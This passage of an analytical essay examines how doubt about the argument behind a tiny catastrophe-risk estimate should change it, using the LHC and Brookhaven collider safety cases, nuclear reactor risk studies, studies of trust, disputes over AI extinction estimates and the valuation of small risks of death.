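Ord and colleagues use retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers, to estimate how often whole arguments fail. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000. One group of researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The raw rate has since risen. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 6 in 10,000 for papers published between 1999 and 2022. Some retractions are for misconduct rather than honest error.

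Many published mistakes don't lead to retractions. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a language model to look for objective errors in 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged at least one error in 99.2% of them, and human reviewers agreed with 83% of the flags they checked. It found a potentially substantive mistake, one that might change a result or mislead readers, in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. The model also missed 40% of the errors that the researchers had planted as a test.

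P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed, could be anything from one in 10,000 to nearly 1, depending on what counts as a flaw. The formula still works if the reader uses the same definition when estimating the chance of catastrophe given a flaw. If a misnumbered equation counts, almost every argument is flawed, but the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is then hardly higher than the report's own figure. If only a fatal error counts, flaws are rare and each one matters more. Multiplying the high rate of trivial flaws by the danger from fatal ones would overstate the risk.

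Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, comes close to doing this. He uses published error rates to suggest a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment was wrong. The one in 10 figure comes from the study of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, where most errors were rounding or copying mistakes. Johnson does add that a wrong assessment wouldn't mean the collider was dangerous.

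A conclusion can also be true even if the argument for it has a serious flaw. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, examined 84 reviews by one unusually careful mathematician. In 28 of the reviews, the mathematician reported a serious error, but a result was false in only 11. According to Branwen's essay, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

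This is some reason to set P(X | not A) low, but a weaker one than it seems. Mathematicians tend to try to prove things they already have good reason to believe, and their trained sense of what is true may lead them to a correct conclusion even when the proof has an error. Someone assessing an event that has never happened has had no chance to develop that sense.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The collider's critics feared that it would make a black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Johnson describes how the case for safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that this one might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, then argued in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this process,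 and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN commissioned more work, which led to a long paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano in 2008.

That paper makes three arguments, each in case the previous ones fail. First, several physical theories imply that small black holes evaporate. Second, cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce. Any black holes they made would move fast enough to pass harmlessly through the Earth, unless they had an electric charge, which would stop them inside it. The Earth's survival is therefore reassuring unless black holes quickly lose their charge, and physicists have reason to think that black holes that can lose their charge would also evaporate. Third, if stable, uncharged black holes do exist, they would either take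 longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster. Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, but this was the chance that one particular star would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. Anyone who allows even a one in a billion chance of a flaw in the astronomy can't justify a figure that low.

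Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety case would need to be. They used expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Destroying the Earth in 2008 would have killed 6.5 billion people, leaving aside future generations. If society will accept at most *L* expected deaths, then

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ *L* / 6,500,000,000.

For illustration, they set *L* at 1,000, which limits the left-hand side to about 1.5 in ten million. They granted that the safety argument might have only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, although experts had taken five years to notice a flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider at Brookhaven. Even so, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the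 final word.

The three arguments together are much stronger than any one of them alone, provided that they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a one in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million, and the chance of disaster when they do could be as high as 15% without exceeding the limit. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a single mistake that defeats all three, they all fail about one time in 1,000, and the chance of disaster when they do would have to be below 0.015%.

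*The error rate of algorithm analyses* (Bernstein, 2025) gives a real example of a shared mistake, in two security proofs for XCB, a method for encrypting disks. A refereed paper in 2007 offered a proof that XCB was secure, and XCB became a standard in 2010. A later refereed paper found a flaw in the proof and replaced it with a proof of a new theorem that covered normal use. In October 2024, two teams published fast attacks that worked in normal use, and one team traced the problem to an error in both proofs.

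To guard against errors in the estimate, Ord and colleagues recommend that other people redo the calculations and check whether different theories and models give the same probability. They also suggest having a team of devil's advocates challenge the assessors. If a model predicts smaller, more common accidents as well as the catastrophe, they suggest comparing those predictions with the record of past accidents. They think such methods could often make an error ten or a hundred times less likely, or better.

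Their demand for further work on the collider was reasonable, but it is less clear that 0.15% was too optimistic. The idea that the collider could make black holes came from speculative theories. If physicists were badly wrong about gravity at these energies, those theories might be wrong too, and the collider might not make black holes. A flaw in the safety case removes a reason for confidence but does not provide a mechanism for destroying the Earth. Someone who put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million, and kept the one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, would get 0.65 expected deaths, far below the limit. The result depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster given a flaw, and neither side had done much to justify an estimate of it.

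Years of running the collider have made a quick disaster much less credible, but they are weaker evidence against a slow one. According to Giddings and Mangano's analysis, as Johnson describes it, a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the planet if there is one extra dimension. The case against such a slow disaster therefore still depends on evidence from stars.

### When the correction matters

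The formula can also be written as

P(X) = P(X | A) + P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

The reader moves the estimate from the report's figure towards the probability that would apply if the argument were flawed. When the report's figure is one in a billion, almost any other probability is higher, so doubt could raise the estimate thousands of times over but lower it by one in a billion at most.

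Doubt about the argument behind a 10% estimate can move the estimate up or down. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed. If the reader would put the risk at 2% without the argument, the corrected estimate is 8.4%. If the reader would otherwise put it at 30%, the corrected estimate is 14%. Distrust alone doesn't determine the direction of the correction, so the reader also needs an estimate of the risk that doesn't rely on the argument. Small doubts matter much less for a 10% estimate than for a tiny one. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the corrected estimate must be between 9.99% and 10.09%.

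Doubt about an estimate near 100% lowers it. Branwen gives the example of an asteroid that is predicted to kill everyone. If it actually had enough force to kill humanity twice, the outcome would be the same, but if its force had been overestimated, half of humanity might survive.

Most of the AI forecasts from the tournaments and surveys are in the middle range, where someone who distrusts a figure of 5% may have reason to raise or lower it. But the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million. If a reader thought there was a 5% chance that the superforecasters' whole picture of AI was wrong, and a one in 1,000 chance of extinction by 2030 if it was, the corrected figure would be about 51 in a million.

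The correction is worth making only when the stakes are high. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire is too small to matter, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths means 1,000 expected deaths.

### A source with a stake in the answer

Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside but warn that people who hope for a particular answer tend to build models that give it, whether they are protesters who expect danger or advocates who expect safety. At CERN, all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety worked in the laboratory's theory division. Mangano was one of them, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position there. Outsiders would have been hard to find, because by CERN's count half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and Johnson thinks the rest are mostly their friends and acquaintances.

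How much should a reassuring report from such a source reassure anyone? Take an invented case in which an AI developer assesses its own product. Beforehand, an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The outsider also thinks that the developer would report "very low" 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 60% of the time if it were high, because of wishful thinking, commercial pressure or honest error. In 1,000 such cases, 200 would be high-risk and 120 of those would get a "very low" report. Of the 800 low-risk cases, 760 would get one. So after reading "very low", the outsider should put the chance of high risk at

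120 / (120 + 760) ≈ 13.6%.

The report lowers the chance that the risk is high only from 20% to about 14%. If the assessor had nothing to gain and called a high risk "very low" only 5% of the time, the same report would lower it to 1.3%.

Bad news from the same developer would be much stronger evidence. The developer would give an answer worse than "very low" in 80 of the 200 high-risk cases and 40 of the 800 low-risk ones, so such an answer should raise the outsider's figure from 20% to 67%.

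More reassuring reports don't help much either. It would take seven independent reports of this quality to bring the chance of high risk just below 1%. Colleagues who face the same pressure aren't independent, and if that pressure determines what they all say, seven of their reports provide no more evidence than one.

In this situation, the size of the developer's estimate hardly affects the total probability of catastrophe. Suppose "high risk" means a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The 13.6% chance of high risk then adds about 1.4 in 10,000 to the total, whether the developer's estimate was one in a million or one in a trillion.

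If a source would give the same answer whatever the truth, its answer shouldn't change anyone's mind. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety reports, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", which Johnson takes as a sign that the work lacked detachment. But Ellis also said that every new worry came back to the cosmic-ray argument, so he may have meant only that the physics was already settled.

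CERN published its reasoning as well as its conclusion, and outsiders can check reasoning regardless of who wrote it. Johnson points out that simple arguments leave little room for bias, since no amount of bias would make someone believe that 2 + 2 = 5. A long argument leaves more room, because it involves many judgements about what to assume and which data to use. A bare opinion gives outsiders nothing to check, so the calculation for the developer applies most fully to opinions, and less as independent people test the argument behind an estimate.

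### Missing numbers

An obvious objection is that nobody knows P(not A) or P(X | not A). Bernstein reviewed claims about how often mathematical analyses of algorithms are wrong, and found only weak evidence either that errors are common or that they are rare. Lamport's 84 reviews, for example, came from one person in one branch of algebra. *Proof errors*, Bernstein's running list of examples, includes counterexamples published in October 2026 to more than 30 claims about the classification of finite simple groups, but it doesn't show what fraction of proofs are wrong.

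Ord and colleagues reply, correctly, that even crude estimates are enough to change how one sees a tiny probability. The corrected estimate stays within a factor of two of the original one in a billion only if P(not A) × P(X | not A) is below about one in a billion. This would be true if, for instance, the argument had a one in 32,000 chance of being flawed and, if it was flawed, the chance of catastrophe was still only one in 32,000. Each of those figures would take a lot of evidence to justify.

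The objection does hold against anyone who treats the corrected figure as a measurement. The example's figure of one in a million came from two numbers that Ord and colleagues chose for illustration, and making each ten times smaller would have given about one in 100 million. The formula is more useful for showing that a report doesn't justify its estimate than for calculating a replacement.

### Pencils and dragons

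Ord and colleagues hold that the argument gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They see no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so they consider it just as likely that the world would end because someone *didn't* drop one, and the two tiny risks cancel.

Some of the collider's defenders joked about the fears in a similar way. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed said there was a minuscule chance that the machine would make dragons that might eat us, since quantum mechanics gives almost everything some probability. Johnson calls this a straw man. The critics based their fears on a particular mechanism that physicists had described in published papers, not on the fact that anything is possible.

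These replies work for pencils and dragons, but they are less decisive when people can tell a plausible story on each side. Stephen Hawking said the collider was vital if humanity was not to "stultify and eventually die out". If we count a small chance that the experiment kills everyone, we would also have to count a small chance that the knowledge from it saves everyone.

It also helps to apply the same estimate to similar cases and see what follows. Suppose scientists began 100,000 new experiments a year and each had a one in a million chance of ending the world. Over 50 years we would expect five catastrophes, and the chance of having none would be less than 1%. Our survival is a good reason not to give every experiment the one in a million from Ord and colleagues' example, though it is imperfect evidence because nobody would be left to record the other outcome. Giving one experiment a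 higher figure than the rest requires something unusual about it, such as a published mechanism for disaster.

### Applying the argument to itself

If any argument can be wrong, so can this one. Ord and colleagues accept that, and suppose very pessimistically that there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example the result is

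0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001,

or about one in ten million. This is ten times lower than their own figure but still a hundred times higher than the report's.

The paper contains at least one error, as it calls the lost Mars Climate Orbiter the "Mars Climate Observer". Like most flaws, this one doesn't affect the paper's argument.

Their reply shows that the basic point holds even under a great deal of doubt. It works because an average of very unequal numbers stays close to the largest one, as with the two experts who gave 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. For the same reason, it doesn't help a reader who has set P(X | not A) too high. Someone who thinks the right corrected figure is probably two in a billion, but gives a 10% chance to one in a million, will also end up near one in ten million.

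### Very small probabilities as grounds for action

If a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability, people can demand almost anything by describing one. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

Ord and colleagues argue that they rely only on a weak form of decision theory, and that a flaw in it would be "very big news". This is their least convincing reply. They assume that a risk is at least as bad as its expected deaths. That holds for someone who multiplies probability by harm, or who is more cautious than that, but not for someone who thinks it reasonable to ignore extremely small probabilities, which is the position at issue.

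Lewis (2023) gives a better answer in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. He accepts that multiplying probability by benefit may go wrong at extreme values, such as a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a benefit of 10⁴⁰, but says that one in a million is far less extreme. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train pilots for engine failure, and nobody thinks they have been tricked into doing so. Governments likewise pay astronomers to look for asteroids, although Lewis puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

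This doesn't tell us where to stop, and Lewis points out that any fixed cut-off can let through small risks that add up to a large one. He roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, we could ignore that risk at every crossing, yet someone who crossed that way once a day for 50 years would face a total risk of about 14%. He therefore suggests taking a risk seriously if there is at least one reasonable way of dividing it up on which it reaches one in a million.

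The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He grants that this could be taken too far, and would rely on the experts who raise a concern to help judge whether it is serious. But he thinks Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The expert medians for this century are several percent, which supports his claim.

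The probability that one action prevents the disaster can still be tiny. If the risk is 5% and a project removes a millionth of it, the project has a one in 20 million chance of preventing the disaster. Lewis would judge the project as part of the larger effort, like a single safety inspection or vote, which almost never decides anything by itself.

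## What distrust does to the use of an estimate in practice

Decision-makers who doubt an estimate usually ignore it, replace it with their own, insist on a safety margin, ask someone else to check it, or refuse to allow the activity being assessed. They could instead adjust the estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, but that is more complicated.

People ignore well-founded estimates as well as doubtful ones. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) give the example of a 2019 report by a panel that the World Health Organization and the World Bank convened. It warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and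 Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation. If so, a more trustworthy estimate might not have helped.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be, and then deciding he should think the question through for himself. One argument for the institute doesn't depend on an estimate of the total risk. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. But this argument requires an estimate of how much their work would help, which may be just as hard to make.

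A safety margin works if the user knows roughly how large the errors usually are. If the failure rates in a model are often wrong by a factor of three, a regulator can require the estimate to be no more than a third of the limit. Such a margin gives little protection when the whole argument behind the estimate might be wrong, because the true risk could then be thousands of times higher than the estimate. An independent reviewer may catch the mistake, but someone still has to act on the review.

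### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a collider about to start at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, might destroy the Earth. The collider would smash gold nuclei together, and the main worry was that this might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar form of matter. A negatively charged strangelet, if one could exist, might fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against this convincing.

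Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, so two groups also used astronomical evidence to bound the risk. Wit Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, and Arnon Dar and colleagues used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode. The bounds covered a ten-year run and depended on how cautious the assumptions were. Kent multiplied such bounds by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths.

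| Bound on the chance of destroying the Earth | First version | Revised version | Expected deaths at the latest bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busza, least cautious | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Busza, middle | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza, most cautious | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Dar, main bound | 1 in 50 million | – | 120 |
| Dar, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | – | 12,000 |

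(Kent's paper also gives Busza's most cautious revised bound as 1 in 100,000, which is where its headline figure of 60,000 expected deaths comes from.)

Both groups originally suggested that these bounds were enough to show the collider was safe. Dar and colleagues called their main result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and wrote that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Busza and colleagues wrote that even their two weaker bounds, including 1 in 5,000, left "a comfortable margin of error".

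Kent pointed out that the claim about 500 million years was wrong. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a 1 in 50 million risk, the chance of destroying the Earth would be about 63%. He also thought it clear that the government would never have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. People can reasonably disagree about that, but Kent's objection to the wording doesn't depend on it, since hardly anyone would find a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth comfortable.

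After his criticism, Busza and colleagues issued a second version of their paper, in which they tightened their bounds tenfold, removed the reassuring descriptions, and said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. They also accepted that some further pessimistic assumptions could invalidate the bounds, and based their case on the theoretical arguments.

Kent considered this an adequate scientific response. But as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based on the first version, and as far as he knew, neither the group nor the laboratory asked the government to reconsider or publicised the changes. In October 2002, with the collider already running, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

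The bounds were consistent with a risk of zero, so none of this means that the collider was dangerous. But nobody had said beforehand what result would stop the experiment, so withdrawing part of the safety case had no consequences. Kent therefore wanted society to agree on acceptable bounds in advance, though he doubted that everyone would settle on one figure. The limits he favoured were far stricter than any the two groups could demonstrate. He also wanted the research done well before the experiment, to leave time for more theory or cautious preliminary tests. If physicists still couldn't establish a tight enough bound, he thought there was a case for postponing the experiment or giving it up.

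An agreed limit could create a problem, because it gives the assessors a target. In Pearl Buck's account, Compton's result came out "slightly less" than the highest risk he would accept. This is one reason it matters that Kent also demands assessors with no stake in the experiment. But such people are hard to find. Kent thanks CERN for financial support in the paper that criticises its panel. The money evidently did not stop him from criticising it, so a rule against any financial connection might have excluded the most useful critic.

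### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once withdrew its support for a reassuring number. The Reactor Safety Study, completed for the commission in 1975 by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first thorough attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents from chains of smaller failures. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team expected most such accidents to kill few people or none. The study's summary for general readers therefore gave an individual's yearly chance of being killed in an accident at any of 100 reactors as 1 in 5 billion, and compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites.

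Critics attacked the calculations and the comparisons, and the commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The group reported in 1978 that the methods were sound and valuable, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. It couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also found that the summary described the study poorly and had been misused in public debate. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable.

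Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, American commercial reactors had run for well under a thousand reactor-years in total. If the chance of a core melt were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, even a thousand reactor-years would carry about a 5% chance of one. A single accident can't establish a rate, but this one did not restore confidence in the figure.

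The accident did restore interest in the methods. A valve had stuck open, and the accident got worse because the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed a lot to the risk, at a time when regulators were concentrating on the sudden rupture of large pipes. In 1988 the commission told operators to examine every plant for such weaknesses, and most used the same kind of analysis as the study. In a 1995 policy statement, the commission encouraged its use throughout nuclear regulation, alongside the older engineering rules.

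By then, regulators mostly wanted to know which parts of a plant contributed most to the risk and whether a proposed change would increase it. These comparisons can be right even when the overall estimate is badly wrong. The ranking of the parts is still right if every accident probability in the model is five times too low, but leaving out fires makes both the ranking and the overall estimate wrong.

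### How people lose trust

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news events about the management of a large nuclear plant near their homes. They said whether each event would raise or lower their trust, and rated how much from 1 to 7. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, received a 7 far more often than good news, such as a year without any reported problems. The only good news that had much effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

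Some of this imbalance is rational. Suppose a resident is 80% sure that a plant's managers are careful. The resident thinks the chance of a serious cover-up in any year is 1% with careful managers and 10% with careless ones. A year without a cover-up should raise the resident's confidence only to about 81%, because even careless managers usually get through a year without one. A cover-up should lower that confidence to 29%, and the resident would then need 25 years without another to return to 80%.

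Later studies suggest that the imbalance is less general than Slovic thought. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, and also among people in the middle, but people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events to fit those views. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Perception Moderate Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) found that the effect also depended on how specific the information was and how risky people considered the industry. All these studies asked people how they would react to imagined news, and they may react differently to real news.

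### Alarming numbers from AI developers

At Brookhaven and in the nuclear industry, critics thought the official estimates were too reassuring. An alarming estimate met similar distrust in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Some took this as candour. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* presented it as what many people in AI only whisper, and Congressman Ted Lieu used the warnings to argue for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch". But according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, was widely treated as either a public relations blunder or fear marketing. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that developers calling for a slowdown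 want relief from their enormous spending. So people who distrusted the companies could explain the same warnings as a way to attract money or an excuse to spend less.

A high risk estimate from a company's staff is fairly strong evidence of what they believe if alarm puts off customers and invites regulation, because they then have little reason to exaggerate. The estimate is weaker evidence if alarm impresses investors. In either case, the staff can be sincere but wrong, a possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor think few commentators considered.

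Critics also challenged the assumption that the people building a technology must know best, for instance in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that the public takes "10%" from a senior scientist as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable" but, Harford reports, added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

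A speaker and a listener can also understand the same number differently. Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. To people outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of this risk, whoever makes them. They republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

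On one view, a forecaster could persuade a sceptic in three ways. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond. The third is to rely on the forecaster's personal judgement, which a good track record might support.

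Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't help either. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that even with the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling which was better.

That number is so large partly because the example spreads the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 100%. Only one question in a hundred can therefore separate the two forecasters, and luck on the others hides the difference between them. If every question were about a 0.1% risk, a few hundred might be enough. The conclusion does hold for errors among much smaller probabilities, since it would still take hundreds of thousands of questions to tell a correct forecast of 1 in 1,000,000 from a forecast of 1 in 100,000.

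Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, they think officials who stop companies from releasing AI models openly must be able to explain why to the people who lose by it, and that citing experts' guess of 5% is not an explanation. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of AI's progress or economic effects, which people can check, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

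The strongest reply is that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Aryeh Englander made this argument in a comment on the original essay, in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, Englander asked, how could they be confident in that claim? And if policies should do some good when the risk is negligible, shouldn't they also do some good when it is high?

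A government that refuses to use an estimate must still decide whether to take precautions. Suppose a precaution would harm society as much as 10,000 deaths, and would halve the risk of an event that kills eight billion people. Judged by expected deaths, it is worth taking if the risk is above 2.5 in a million. A government that turns it down is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or the precaution less effective, or expected deaths the wrong measure. It doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2% or 17% to make this decision, and one reader of Hanania thought those two figures call for much the same policy.

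Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this kind of arithmetic can justify almost any drastic measure with a number nobody can defend. They also put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and for that reason leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. Kent put the burden on the laboratory, because it was exposing everyone else to the danger. Both positions rest on a reasonable principle, since restrictions take freedom away from developers and a dangerous technology puts people at risk without their consent. But the unreliability of the estimates can't settle who should bear the burden, because it weakens a case for restrictions that depends on a 10% forecast as much as a case against them that depends on a 0.01% forecast.

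Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that forecasters may expect disasters to be rare because they expect governments to regulate, in which case it would be a mistake to cite their forecasts as a reason not to regulate.

Even an accurate probability may not tell a government what to do. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a 5% risk from terrorists using AI to design a virus and a 5% risk of losing control of AI systems call for different precautions. Breakthrough Journal recommends examining particular routes to disaster instead of arguing about one number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities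 as a useful addition to scenarios and descriptions in words. The two approaches are fairly compatible, since an expert can give a probability for each route and the reasons for it.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026), Lohn proposes reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility, alongside or instead of a probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, which differs from a degree of belief, which is a probability. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't happen.

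Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know of one star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides can't give a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance. If you assume that the hidden sides are like those you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3. But you could also assume that each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank, and then the probability is

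1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2 = 5/12,

or about 42%. Someone who reports only a probability hides that choice.

Suppose someone offers you a ticket that pays $6 if the die shows a star. On average it is worth between $1 and $4, depending on the hidden sides, so it is worth buying at 50 cents but not at $5. At $3, Belief and Plausibility don't settle whether to buy it, while someone who settled on a probability of 1/3 would value the ticket at $2 and turn it down. Belief and Plausibility do show you that your decision depends on the hidden sides, so it might be worth paying to look at one before you bet.

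An expert's 25% estimate of the chance of extinction could reflect two very different states of knowledge. The expert might have strong evidence on both sides and no ignorance, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%, or almost no evidence, with Belief at 0.1% and Plausibility at 99.7%. Lohn's method gives a probability of 25% in both cases because it divides the evidence for extinction by the total evidence for and against. More research could change the estimate much more in the second case than in the first.

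In the second case, a decision-maker also loses clear guidance on how much to do. A government would do almost nothing if it acted on Belief and almost anything if it acted on Plausibility, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. Lohn acknowledges that large Plausibility figures might look alarming and prompt more aggressive policies.

Combining experts' judgments makes the problem worse, because the result can vary widely with what the rest of their confidence represents. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the remainder is instead confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts would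 still be putting numbers on something unknowable, and that they have less practice at giving these numbers than at giving probabilities.

Policymakers who ask an expert for the probability of a catastrophe should also ask how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it. The expert can answer in words, which avoids most of the problems with the arithmetic. At Brookhaven, officials who asked about the evidence against a catastrophe might have learned that the theoretical arguments were strong, but that the Moon's survival alone was much less reassuring than the first report suggested.

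## The risks people say they would accept and the risks they take

Even if everyone trusts a risk estimate, they still have to decide whether the risk is worth taking. To learn what people find acceptable, researchers can study their revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices imply they would pay or accept, or ask them for their stated preferences. For tiny chances of death, the two can differ by a factor of millions.

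### The price of a small risk

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Economists can use wages to work out what people charge for accepting one. Suppose two jobs are alike, except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,300 more. Ten thousand people in the riskier job would together earn an extra $13 million a year, and on average one more of them would die. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. An extra 1 in 10,000 chance is 100 micromorts, so each worker gets $13 per micromort.

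Purchases can yield the same kind of figure. If drivers will pay up to $650 for a safety feature that lowers their chance of dying in a crash by 1 in 20,000, they also value a statistical life at $13 million.

Nobody has to be willing to die for $13 million for this to make sense, since the figure is only a rate of exchange for small risks. Estimates of it vary, partly because real jobs differ in many other ways and workers may misjudge the dangers. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, give a usual range of $1.7 million to $7 million. US government agencies now routinely use $10 million or more, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

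At an illustrative $13 million, a one-in-a-million risk is worth $13 and a one-in-a-billion risk is worth about one cent.

### A pill for a million francs

In February 1998, members of a French research centre in quantitative economics received an e-mail asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would get a million francs (€152,450), tax-free. Of the 64 people who replied, 33 said they would refuse.

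The offer was more than ten million times what a one-in-a-billion risk of death should cost at $13 million per statistical life. Chanel and Chichilnisky point out that each refusal implies the person valued their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output at the time. Ignorance of statistics probably doesn't explain the refusals, because 84% of the group had taken or taught graduate courses in the subject.

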